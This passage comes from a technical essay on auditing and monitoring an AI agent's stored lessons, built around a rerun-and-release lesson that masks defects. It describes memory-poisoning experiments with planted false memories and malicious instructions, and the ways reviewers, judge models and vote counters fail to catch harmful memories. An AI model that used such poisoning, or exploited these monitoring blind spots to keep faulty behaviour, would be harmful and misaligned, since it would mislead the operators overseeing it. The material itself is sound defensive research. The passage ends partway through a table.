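The vote added only 1.5 points of EDV's 6.4-point gain, and it added 0.4 points to ReasoningBank. Most of EDV's gain came from an earlier step, in which a separate model compared several attempts. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs.

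EDV's reviewers would probably approve the deployment agent's lesson, because they read existing evidence without testing anything, and the evidence that day is that the rerun passed. Multiple attempts would help if one of the models opened the failure log and found a real fault, because the third model could then compare that attempt with the others. The company would need a test copy of its system to run these attempts, since it can't release the same change to customers four times.

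The voting prompt puts retrieved lessons in the same field as official policy, a flaw that other designs should avoid. The researchers acknowledge that this can expose reviewers to earlier errors. With L-118 in that field, a reviewer could mistake the rerun habit for company policy and approve a checklist that repeats it.

### When models agree

Larger studies give less reason to expect that different models will make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers where the right choice was known. The errors of ten judges built on small open models had an average correlation of 0.21. Their ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, by the formula for correlated observations.

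GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes are worth about 1.4 independent votes. If each model is wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's own. It was 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, so mixing the two kinds adds independent evidence. But the small models are wrong more often. On one dataset, adding small models to a panel of leading ones gave 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three models above. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% against 68.0%.

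Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. None of these studies tested lessons from an agent's memory, but several models could plausibly all take a passing test as a good sign. Agreement is even less useful when most of the store is already wrong. In that situation, Chen and colleagues' majority gate kept admitting the error.

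A model that reviews its own lessons may also favour them. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other judges gave. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. An auditor therefore has to measure this bias for each model instead of applying one standard correction.

The same reviewer can also change over time. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) describes how the calligraphy business used models to search about 4,000 recorded conversations for failures. The same prompt, run weeks apart, differed by 30–50% in how readily it detected them. If a model finds fewer wrong lessons in June than in May, it may only have been less sensitive in June.

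Adding a fixed set of lessons with known verdicts to every review would reveal such changes and show which errors the reviewing models share. Asking a model for evidence instead of a verdict also helps. The model could quote the passage in a source episode that supports each part of a lesson, and ordinary software can check that the quotation appears in the episode. A person still has to judge whether it supports the lesson.

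### What human reviewers miss

People caught between 57% and 63% of the failures that the calligraphy business recorded. In 19 cases where agents redid settled work, a person caught 14, automated checks caught five, and written rules caught none. The business later pointed out that it had found those cases by searching for a person's corrections, so the count could not include mistakes that a rule had prevented.

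The business also reports that the relevant rule was already in the agent's context in about 91% of the failures. The exact figure is doubtful because models labeled the failures, and the labels cover only failures that someone noticed. Still, a reviewer who finds a correct rule in the store shouldn't assume that the agent follows it.

Reviewers may tire while reading 299 lessons, and rarity alone also makes people miss things. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an early experiment on visual search found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. If reviewers also missed 30% of wrong lessons when 1% of lessons were wrong, they would need the sample of 427.

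Experts have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than when they searched for the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Reading lessons differs from searching images, and reviewers could err by flagging harmless lessons rather than missing wrong ones. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that when targets are rare, searchers mostly become less willing to call something a target, not less able to see it. They also describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As examples of a category became rarer, people began to include items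 they would previously have left out. Reviewers of lessons seldom get quick feedback either, so their judgments might shift in the same way.

Adding known targets can help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on 10% of screens. The students found more Ts when the researchers added screens with known Ts and gave feedback. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added targets were of that kind. Wrong lessons planted in a review should therefore resemble the ones an auditor most fears, such as rules with a missing condition.

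The auditor can also use planted lessons to measure how well a reviewer recognizes wrong ones. Someone who catches 14 of 20 has a recognition rate of about 70%, which the auditor can put into the sampling formula. The planted lessons have to stay in the review queue and never enter the agent's memory. This method has limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

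Showing a reviewer a model's verdict can make the reviewer less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so the size of the effect may differ for real products or for people reviewing an agent's lessons.

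A sensible precaution is to have the human reviewer read the lesson and its source episodes and write down a verdict before seeing the model's verdict. If the two differ, someone can test the lesson.

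## Testing a lesson by removing it or trying to refute it

Reading the rerun lesson, L-118, can't show whether the agent would behave differently without it, but paired runs can. The effect of a lesson is

effect = average of (score with the lesson − score without it)

where the average covers a set of tasks and several repeats of each. A negative effect means that the lesson does harm. (AgingBench's conditions locate the stage at which an agent loses a stored fact, while this difference shows whether one stored item matters at all.)

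### Setting up a fair pair

For L-118, both runs should start just after a test has failed. If they started earlier, the test might fail in one run and pass in the other, and the lesson would come up in only one of them. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) branches runs this way, restoring the agent's recorded state just before an action and letting both versions continue to the end of the task.

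Comparing one run with the lesson to one run without it proves little. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, with or without the lesson. The two runs would still end differently in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a lesson with no effect could easily seem to have changed the result. Even an identical prompt can give different results. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) attributes this partly to graphics processors and to the way providers batch requests. Using the same random seed in both runs removes some of the noise, and repeating the pair averages out more of it.

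The auditor also has to decide whether to repeat the memory search after removing the lesson. If the search is repeated, another memory may take the lesson's place, so the two runs differ in both the missing lesson and the added memory. Keeping the other retrieved memories fixed isolates the lesson's effect, while repeating the search gives a better idea of what deletion would do in practice. Pan and colleagues instead have a model rewrite the suspect memory to remove the harmful instruction and keep everything else, which also leaves the length and layout of the prompt almost unchanged.

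The deployment agent's usual grader can't supply the score, because it would give careless and careful releases the same mark. The auditor needs to use test failures whose causes are already known, and give the agent a point each time it releases a sound change or holds back a faulty one. If the agent always investigates correctly without the lesson, and we ignore defects unrelated to the failed test, the results would look like this.

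| Cause of the failed test | Share of failures | Right decision with L-118 | Right decision without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow network | 85% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Collision in the checkout code | 15% | 33% | 100% | −67 points |
| All failures | 100% | 90% | 100% | −10 points |

An auditor who replayed only network failures would find no effect, no matter how many times they repeated the runs. Breaking the result down by cause of failure is therefore more useful than repeating the same few tasks more times.

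### When several notes say the same thing

By April, the rerun habit may also appear in a release checklist and in the notes on a second service. If the auditor removes only L-118, the agent can read the checklist and rerun the test anyway. The paired run would show no effect, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that L-118 is harmless.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose two notes each reduce the score by Δ, and having both is no worse than having one. If u is the score with neither note, then

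score with both notes = u − Δ

score after removing either one = u − Δ

score after removing both = u

When two or more notes state the same lesson, removing any one of them has no effect, because at least one copy remains.

Their system, MeClear, avoids this problem by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It puts the retrieved memories in a random order, adds them one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. Whichever duplicate comes first is assigned the whole loss of Δ, so over many random orders, each memory in a group of r duplicates averages −Δ/r. MeClear then hides the worst memories until the agent gets the task right, without deleting anything from the store.

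The researchers tested this by planting false memories in long simulated conversations. The agent read five memories for each question.

| Planted in the five memories | False memories found, removing one at a time | Found by MeClear | Questions put right, removing one at a time | Put right by MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false memory | 68.3% | 83.2% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Two paraphrases of the same falsehood | 12.3% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 68.4% |

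When there was one false memory, removing memories one at a time corrected nearly as many answers as the more complicated method. When there were two paraphrases of the same false memory, it almost always failed. In one case, the correct answer was that some dogs were confused by snow, but two planted memories described them as excited or thrilled. Either memory alone was enough to produce the wrong answer, so removing one did not correct it. In another case, one-at-a-time removal wrongly identified a harmless memory as the cause.

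These rates come from cases where the researchers had confirmed that the planted memories caused the failure. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a failure comes from memory, and real duplicates may be harder to recognise than two paraphrases. The blind spot follows from logic, though, and doesn't depend on these details.

MeClear's method suits an auditor who doesn't suspect a particular memory. An operator can test all 32 combinations of five memories, but 20 memories form more than a million combinations and would need sampling. An auditor who already suspects L-118 can remove it along with everything that repeats it. A text search will find the obvious copies, and provenance records should identify the memories derived from L-118, including the episodes in which the agent reran a test.

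That search may miss copies that are worded differently. Restoring a snapshot from before the lesson existed removes those too, but it also removes every good lesson the agent has learned since, which could itself change the score. Comparing the old snapshot with and without L-118 solves this problem.

| Memory store for the run | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|
| Current store | How the agent behaves now |
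| Current store without L-118 | Whether deleting the lesson alone would help |
| Current store without L-118, its copies and its descendants | Whether the auditor has found everything that sustains the habit |
| Snapshot from before 14 January | How the agent behaves with no trace of the lesson |
| The same snapshot with L-118 added | What the lesson does when nothing else repeats it |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of L-118 without interference from duplicates. If the third row still looks like the first but the fourth doesn't, the search probably missed a copy. The auditor doesn't need to work out which member of the group matters most, since any one of them could keep the habit going.

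### Trying to refute a lesson before storing it

The same comparison can be used to decide whether a lesson enters memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a preliminary study of the ordinary method, in which an agent finishes a task, writes a lesson in free text and adds it to memory. The study compared the agent with and without each lesson on four groups of tasks: slight variations of the original task, different tasks that required the same behaviour, tasks that looked similar but required different behaviour, and tasks the agent had already solved.

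Many lessons helped on the tasks they were meant for but did harm on lookalike tasks. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on lookalikes and on tasks already solved. Errors accumulated as the agent stored one lesson after another, especially when the only requirement was that a lesson improve its original task. Adding a condition repaired many of the lessons that were useful but harmful, which supports the view that lessons are often wrong because they lack a condition.

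Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), requires each proposed lesson to have four parts. One of their examples concerns an agent that books flights.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The user asks for a round trip and gives the places and both dates |
| Change in behaviour | Select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching |
| Expected effect | The search includes an outbound and a return flight |
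| Check | A program inspects the booking database |

A small model or a fixed rule, rather than the agent, decides whether the current task meets the condition, and the lesson applies only if it does. This addresses a problem Liang and colleagues found, that agents often ignore the limits written into a note, although the model or rule can also make mistakes.

FGSE then applies the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of cases. By default, it uses 8 cases that the lesson should help with, 16 designed to refute it, and 16 that the agent already solves. The refuting cases include situations close to the edge of the condition, similar tasks that fall outside it, related tasks solved in the past, and decoys that look right but need different behaviour. They come from old tasks, altered versions of the original episode, and new cases generated by a model. FGSE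 discards any case that the check can't score reliably.

The agent stores the lesson only if it meets all three requirements:

average gain on the cases it should help ≥ 0.03

share of refuting cases that it fails ≤ 0.05

average loss on the cases already solved ≤ 0.01

Scores run from 0 to 1. A lesson fails a refuting case if the score drops or the expected effect doesn't appear. The average loss counts only the drops, so improving one task doesn't offset breaking another that was already solved.

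A lesson has to pass all 16 refuting cases, because a single failure is 6.25% and exceeds the limit. The requirement for gain is much easier to meet. If the agent runs each of the eight cases once and each scores 0 or 1, one extra success raises the average by 12.5 points, four times the required gain, so a lucky run could make a useless lesson look helpful. Passing all 16 refuting cases isn't conclusive either, because a lesson that fails 10% of such cases would pass all 16 about 18% of the time.

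If a lesson helps but fails some refuting cases, FGSE allows one attempt to narrow its condition, provided that a narrower condition could separate the failures from the successes. If the narrowed version fails, FGSE rejects the lesson. In one example, the agent's proposed lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This failed three of the 16 refuting cases, some of which asked for a second event or a cancellation. The narrowed lesson applied only when exactly one event matched and the user wanted to change its time. It passed all 16, but the gain on the target cases fell from 10.4% to 7.6%.

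### What the refuting cases added

In one run, FGSE accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 met the requirement for gain, but FGSE rejected them because they failed an average of 23% of the cases meant to refute them. A system that tested only for gain would have stored those 101 too.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the share of accepted lessons that later harmed performance on separate tasks, and the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites.

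| Version | Harmful accepted lessons | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No refuting cases | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| No cases already solved | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| No narrowing | 4.4% | 37.1% |
| A model judges the results, with no programmed check | 9.4% | 36.7% |
| Lessons in free text | 11.3% | 35.6% |
| No monitoring after acceptance | 6.5% | 39.0% |

Removing the refuting cases nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons, and replacing the programmed check with a model raised it almost as much. FGSE also monitors lessons after accepting them and stops retrieving those that repeatedly fail to have their expected effect. Without this monitoring, the harmful share was 6.5% instead of 3.6%, so the lower share is not due to the entrance test alone.

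The 3.6% may also be too low. The same paper reports the rate of harmful lessons on each benchmark, from 1.9% on school mathematics to 13.1% on long conversations. The rate is above 3.6% on ten of the 14 benchmarks, and the unweighted average is 7.4%. These figures might come from a weaker version of the test, since most of their refutation failure rates exceed the 5% limit, but Tang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparisons between versions of the test seem more reliable than the 3.6% figure.

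The method is expensive too. Running 40 cases with and without a lesson takes 80 runs, before any repeats. If the deployment agent proposed ten lessons a month, testing them would take 800 runs, compared with its 1,000 real tasks. An operator could save money by testing only the lessons that would affect costly decisions.

### Three test sets for the rerun lesson

Before testing L-118 this way, the auditor has to fill in its missing parts. The condition is that any integration test fails. The change is to rerun the test and release if it passes. The expected effect is a faster release with no extra defects, and the check compares the agent's decision with the known state of the code. Since L-118 could improve the score only by saving time, the target cases need a deadline, and a sound release that misses it has to count as a failure.

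| Test set | Cases for L-118 | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Should help (8) | Sound changes that failed because of a slow network, on different services and at different times of day | Rerun and release before the deadline |
| Should refute (16) | Four collisions in the checkout code that make a test fail one run in three | Read the failure log and hold the release |
| | Four network timeouts caused by a slow query in the new code | Trace the timeout and hold the release |
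| | Four tests that fail only when they run in a certain order | Find out whether customers could trigger the same order |
| | Four past failures where the agent read the log and found a fault | Find the fault again |
| Already solved (16) | Ordinary releases that went well, with and without failed tests | Release as before |

L-118 would almost certainly fail the test. It gets a collision case right only if the rerun also fails, and the chance that all four reruns fail is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. If the auditor had instead drawn 16 failures at random from the agent's work, where the lesson is wrong 10% of the time, L-118 would have had an 18% chance of passing.

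Narrowing could then produce "rerun the test if the failure log shows a network timeout; otherwise investigate". This version passes the collision cases, but it can still fail when a slow query in the new code causes the timeout, because the log looks the same even though the code is at fault. The auditor would have to add another condition, such as requiring that the timeout also affect unchanged services. FGSE would reject the lesson instead, since it allows only one attempt. A person could reasonably try again, but should use new cases each time, because the condition may otherwise fit the test cases without working on real tasks.

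These cases are fairly easy to think of once someone knows about the collision, but in January nobody did. Late bug tickets and reports of past outages are better sources of such cases than the six episodes behind the lesson.

### Training a cheaper detector

Paired runs are too slow to carry out before every action. DriftGuard does them in advance and uses the results to train a smaller model that scores each retrieved memory in a single pass.

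To create the training data, the researchers neutralise one retrieved memory at a time and compare the rest of the run with the original. They repeat this three times and use a majority vote to decide whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack stopped succeeding, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded. A 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict these four outcomes from the information available to the agent before it acts. In use, if any of the four predicted probabilities is above a threshold, a stronger model rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

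This added 1.5 seconds per task, while running the paired comparisons on the spot took roughly 20 times as long. The defence worked well against three kinds of planted attack. On one benchmark, DriftGuard cut the success rate of attacks that insert an explicit malicious instruction from 46.7% without a defence to 5.3%, and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 47.7% to 77.3%.

The detector itself is less precise than those figures might suggest. On the hardest of three detection benchmarks, about 4% of the retrieved memories were harmful. At a setting that flagged 10% of the harmless memories, DriftGuard caught 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 5 with examples in its prompt. Out of 1,000 memories, DriftGuard would flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. These flags may be acceptable when they only lead to a careful rewrite, but they would be a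 poor basis for deleting lessons automatically.

Pan and colleagues tested DriftGuard only on planted attacks, so its value for honest errors is unproven, and there is reason to doubt that it would catch L-118. The lesson involves no attack and breaks no policy. The task was already recorded as a success, so removing the lesson can't make it "recover". DriftGuard could still detect a change of action, but only if a model had first removed the rerun advice. A model asked to remove harmful instructions might well leave it in, because "Rerun a failed test and continue if it passes" looks like normal engineering advice.

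An operator could train a similar detector on wrong lessons that agents wrote themselves, using outcomes from outside the loop. This might be worth trying because the existing detector learned something about when a memory does harm, and conditional lessons require the same kind of judgment. When the researchers removed the current task's history from its input, its average precision on one benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.47. But the detector learned from removing single memories, so it has the same problem with duplicates, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

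### Ignoring the lesson on a few real tasks

Old and invented tasks may not resemble the agent's current work. An operator can get evidence from real tasks through randomized deviation, in which software hides the lesson from the agent on a small random share of the tasks where it would normally apply. The operator then records what happens without the lesson.

Without this step, the ordinary log may be of little use however long it grows. Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, its log can't be used to work out what any single memory contributes. Suppose the agent always reads two memories and succeeds 70% of the time. This could happen if it would succeed 50% of the time with no memories and each one adds ten points, or if it would succeed 90% of the time with none and each one subtracts ten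 points. Success would be 70% for every pair in both cases, so logging more episodes wouldn't show which is true. Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none of them could be used to determine the value of a single memory.

The proposed remedy, LEDGER, varies how many memories the agent reads and gives some of the places to relevant memories that the agent has seldom retrieved. On one set of questions, this raised the share of memories whose value could be determined from the log from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On another set, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The loss came mainly from questions where the usual search had already found all the right evidence, because LEDGER sometimes replaced part of it. Choosing memories at random 10% of the time lowered accuracy on the first set by 3.0 points, and the value of almost none of the memories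 could be determined.

"Determined" here means only that the log varies enough to calculate a value. LEDGER's error bounds assume that the memories an agent retrieves are unrelated to how hard the question is. Relevance search can break that assumption, as in the memory-reward trap. Behnam also gives each memory one average value, but a conditional lesson can have a good average and still fail badly in one situation.

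Testing one named lesson is simpler. The software can wait until the search has selected L-118 and then decide at random whether to hide it. A task's difficulty can't influence that choice, so the tasks with the lesson and the tasks without it are comparable on average. When the software hides L-118, it must also hide copies of the lesson and episodes that show the agent rerunning tests, or the agent may rerun them anyway.

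If the operator hides L-118 on 10% of its 100 monthly tasks, the agent properly investigates ten test failures a month. Counting defects among so few releases would take a long time to show a difference, but the failure logs are useful much sooner. With the collision causing 15% of failures, the chance that at least one investigated failure comes from it is 80% after one month and 96% after two. The agent would then see the evidence that its habit had kept it from reading, and consolidation could use these episodes without counting the lesson's influence as support.

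The main drawback is the time spent investigating harmless failures. If each investigation takes half an hour, ten a month take five hours, and on average 8.5 of the ten will turn up only a slow network. In return, the company avoids about one defect a month. This is a favourable case because ignoring L-118 makes the agent more careful.

An operator should not have an agent ignore a lesson such as "confirm that the bank account is verified before a payment run" when real money is involved, because that would make the agent less careful. The same applies wherever a mistake would be irreversible, break the law, or harm people who haven't agreed to take part. The operator can instead use a test copy, or have the agent plan the task with and without the lesson and carry out only the plan that uses it. Comparing the plans shows whether the lesson changes behaviour, but not which behaviour gives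 the better result.

Randomly deviating from a single lesson is a standard experimental idea, but neither Behnam's experiments nor the other tests described here applied it to an agent over months of work. It is therefore reasonable to expect the method to be useful for entrenched lessons, but this has not yet been shown.

### What all these tests depend on

FGSE, DriftGuard and simple paired runs all need a grader that doesn't make the same mistake as the agent. Harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 9.4% when a model replaced the programmed checks, which gives some idea of how much harm a weaker grader can let through. Most benchmarks come with a reliable check, but a company has to build its own. For the deployment agent, this means planting known faults in a copy of the code or waiting for outcomes that arrive late.

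Most of these tests also need tasks that the agent can repeat. It can rerun a failed software test if the company has kept the code, settings and model, but it can't repeat a negotiation with a supplier under the same conditions, because the supplier will remember the first attempt. Simulated people can stand in for real ones, but the test then depends on how realistic they are. Randomized deviation is more useful for lessons from tasks like negotiation, because it doesn't require anyone to do the same task twice.

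The hardest requirement is finding cases that the lesson's author didn't think of. Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter version of their rule limits the risk of a wrong decision, but only for cases like those the test generator produces. If real work differs from those cases by ρ (the largest difference between the probabilities of any kind of event in the two), the actual failure rate can be up to ρ higher. Suppose the generator produces only network failures, but 15% of real failures are collisions. Then ρ is 0.15, and a lesson with a perfect test result could still fail on up to 15% of real cases; L-118 would pass the test and fail on 10% of them.

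A model that left out a condition when writing a lesson may overlook the same condition when inventing cases to refute the lesson. One way to measure this is to take conditional rules known to be correct, delete the condition from each, and submit them to the test as if they were new lessons. The share that passes is an estimate of how often the test would miss lessons like L-118.

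## Statistics for slow change

Paired runs and refuting cases are useful once someone suspects a lesson is wrong. Before that, the only evidence against lesson L-118 may be ten extra defects a month among 1,000 releases. Statistical monitoring can detect a rise that small, but how quickly depends mainly on which releases it counts.

### Why a monthly success rate isn't enough

Suppose the company compares the defect rate before 14 January, when the agent wrote the lesson, with the rate afterwards. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁, and it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. In each group it needs about

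n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

releases. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, for a test that looks for change in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Releases counted | Defect rate before | Defect rate after | Releases needed in each group | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 6% | about 8,150 | 8 months |
| Only those with a failed test | 5% | 15% | about 140 | 6 weeks |

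Counting all releases shrinks the difference from ten percentage points to one. The required sample size depends on the square of that difference, so the company needs almost 60 times as many releases, but counting all of them gives it only ten times as many per month. If it compared just one month before with one month after, it would detect the overall rise about one time in six.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, asks instead how small a change a fixed number of outcomes can reveal. For n outcomes and a known starting rate, the smallest detectable change is

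δ = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √n

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the change, and the z values again come from the chosen false-alarm and detection rates. With a one-sided 5% limit and an 80% chance of detection, a month of 1,000 releases can reveal a rise of about 1.8 points, but the actual rise is one point. The 100 releases with a failed test can reveal a rise of about 6 points, and there the actual rise is ten.

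More data helps if it is the same kind of data. In Şenol's simulations of 100-turn conversations, a single conversation was enough to detect only drops in accuracy of about 50 points, while pooling 18 conversations made drops of 10 points detectable. Pooling different kinds of task can hide a drop. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored a stream of answers whose quality fell in one topic only. A single monitor for all topics never detected the fall, even when it had an expensive model check 30% of the answers, while separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same number of checks. A company with many deployment agents should therefore pool their failed-test releases only if the agents share the lesson. Separate memories can end up in such different states that their average describes none of them.

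### Adding up the evidence release by release

A before-and-after comparison also requires someone to choose the dates. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running score. After each release, the software updates the score as

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The amount xₙ is ln(p₁/p₀) if the release had a defect and ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] if it was sound. For a rise from 5% to 15%, a defect adds 1.10 and a sound release subtracts 0.11, so about ten sound releases cancel one defect. When 5% of releases are faulty, there are 19 sound releases for each defect and the score keeps falling back to zero. At 15% there are fewer than six, so it climbs.

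Dividing the threshold by the average climb per release gives a first approximation to the delay. The table uses a threshold of 4.

| | Releases with a failed test | All releases |
|---|---|---|
| Rise being tested | 5% to 15% | 5% to 6% |
| Change in score for a defect | +1.10 | +0.182 |
| Change in score for a sound release | −0.111 | −0.0106 |
| Average climb per release after the rise | 0.070 | 0.00099 |
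| Approximate delay | 57 releases (17 days) | 4,000 releases (4 months) |
| Approximate interval between false alarms | 1,500 releases (15 months) | 55,000 releases (4½ years) |

The first delay is a slight overestimate; an exact calculation gives about 49 releases. But the comparison favors the first column, which has more frequent false alarms. Raising its threshold to about 5.3 would space its false alarms 4½ years apart too, and the delay would still be only about 75 releases, or three weeks.

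The 5% starting rate comes from all releases, so it may be too low for this CUSUM. If releases with a failed test already had a defect rate above about 9% before the agent learned L-118, the CUSUM would climb steadily even if the lesson had no effect. The starting rate should therefore come from earlier releases with a failed test, or from randomized deviation.

Many memory systems keep a cruder running score, adding a vote for each success and removing one for each failure. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Steps into One* that a counter with equal votes and an upper limit is a CUSUM tuned to the wrong change. If a healthy memory fails 5% of the time, equal votes are suited to detecting a jump to 95%. A lesson that fails 15% of the time still gains a net seven votes in every ten uses, on average.

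Counters without an upper limit are worse, because the votes a lesson received earlier can keep it in memory after it starts failing more often. Zhou and colleagues' formulas imply that a counter like ACE's would have at least a 70% chance of never retiring a lesson whose failure rate rose to 15%, and one like ExpeL's would have at least a 97% chance. These probabilities assume that someone counts every late defect.

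They also compared the rules on 156 stored answers that had become outdated because the facts behind them had changed. The vote counters left about half of these in use at the end, and the average answer was used roughly 4,000 times, with the count capped at 10,000 per answer. A CUSUM with weights fitted to each memory left 2% in use, with an average of 67 uses. These cases were easy because most of the outdated answers failed at least three-quarters of the time and a program could check them exactly. When the researchers replayed real changes to Wikidata, which were usually small, the CUSUM left 37% of the outdated memories in use and the counters left 84%.

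A rule can also discard lessons too quickly. *MetaAct* (2026) describes a shopping agent that kept a lesson after three uses only if at least half of the tasks that used it had succeeded. The agent's ordinary success rate was 22%, so a lesson with no effect had an 88% chance of failing the first check. Even a lesson that doubled the success rate would have failed 59% of the time. The agent's score rose by 0.08 with this rule, compared with 3.3 when the researchers froze the initial lessons.

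### Tests that stay valid when checked every day

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. Twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Li tried a common form of repeated testing, which retests the most recent results after every new one. It raised alarms on 75% of streams in one dataset and 67% in another, though nothing in those streams had changed.

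One solution is to treat the evidence as a bet. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that L-118 has raised the defect rate above 5%. If a release has a defect, it multiplies the money by 0.15/0.05, or 3. If the release is sound, it multiplies the money by 0.85/0.95, or 0.895. When the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1

so the bet has no tendency to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α to at most α. For a 5% limit, the alarm level is 20. Statisticians call this running total an e-process, and the limit holds however often anyone checks it, as *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) sets out for another use.

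If L-118 starts doing harm on the day the agent writes it, the bet reaches 20 after about 43 failed-test releases. The log records the lesson's creation date, so the software can start the bet then. But if the lesson turns harmful only after 100 harmless uses, the bet will have lost so much that it needs about 72 extra releases to recover. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its score can't fall below zero, though it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes "e-detectors", which build CUSUM-style scores from e-processes. They have an advantage over classical CUSUM, whose thresholds usually depend on knowing the distribution of results before the change or assuming a simple form for it.

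A system can also use a bet to decide when to start trusting a memory. Zhou and colleagues had their system answer questions by its normal reasoning while they checked what the stored answer would have been and bet that it would be more useful. In one example, the evidence for the memory reached the 20-to-1 level after 33 checked answers. A later change of facts cut the memory's reliability from 100% to 37%, and the system retired it at the fourth check, using a CUSUM with a threshold of 7.

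### Watching hundreds of lessons at once

Suppose the store holds 300 lessons, each used 100 times a month, and the company runs the CUSUM with threshold 4 on every one. Each lesson would produce a false alarm every 15 months, so the company would get about 20 a month. Raising the threshold to about 9.4 would reduce that to roughly one a year for the whole store, with a detection delay of about 134 uses per lesson.

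The standard correction for the betting test is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of lessons. Li also uses it to monitor many combinations of topic and quality measure. With 300 lessons, each lesson's bet must reach 300/0.05, or 6,000, before it counts as an alarm. The delay rises only from 43 uses to 124 because the money grows by multiplication.

Each time a memory is reworded, it needs a fresh test. Zhou and colleagues give the j-th test of a memory a limit of 6δ/(π²j²), so that the limits add up to no more than δ over any number of tests. With δ at 5%, the tenth version of L-118 would need about 115 uses to trigger an alarm. If the nightly consolidation reworded it every month, it would get only 100 uses before the next test began, and the monitor might never raise an alarm. An operator could reduce the problem by rewriting lessons less often, or by having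 a person confirm that a new wording means the same as the old one so that the same test can continue.

None of these methods work for rarely used lessons. "Small database changes don't need a backup" applies twice a month, so collecting even 57 uses would take more than two years. Reviewers have to check lessons like that by reading them and deliberately testing them.

An alarm also doesn't show which lesson is at fault, because a faulty release counts against every lesson the agent read before it, and several alarms may go off together. The Bonferroni correction still limits the chance of any false alarm when the starting rates are right, but finding the cause requires paired runs.

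### How quickly sequential tests have worked

Researchers have applied tests like these to several parts of AI systems. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) simulates a tool that secretly becomes unreliable, after which a rare warning signal becomes more common. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a learned CUSUM to find where a model's text stops being true. Li tested whether a betting test would detect that a grader model had been given stricter instructions.

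| What changed | Source | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
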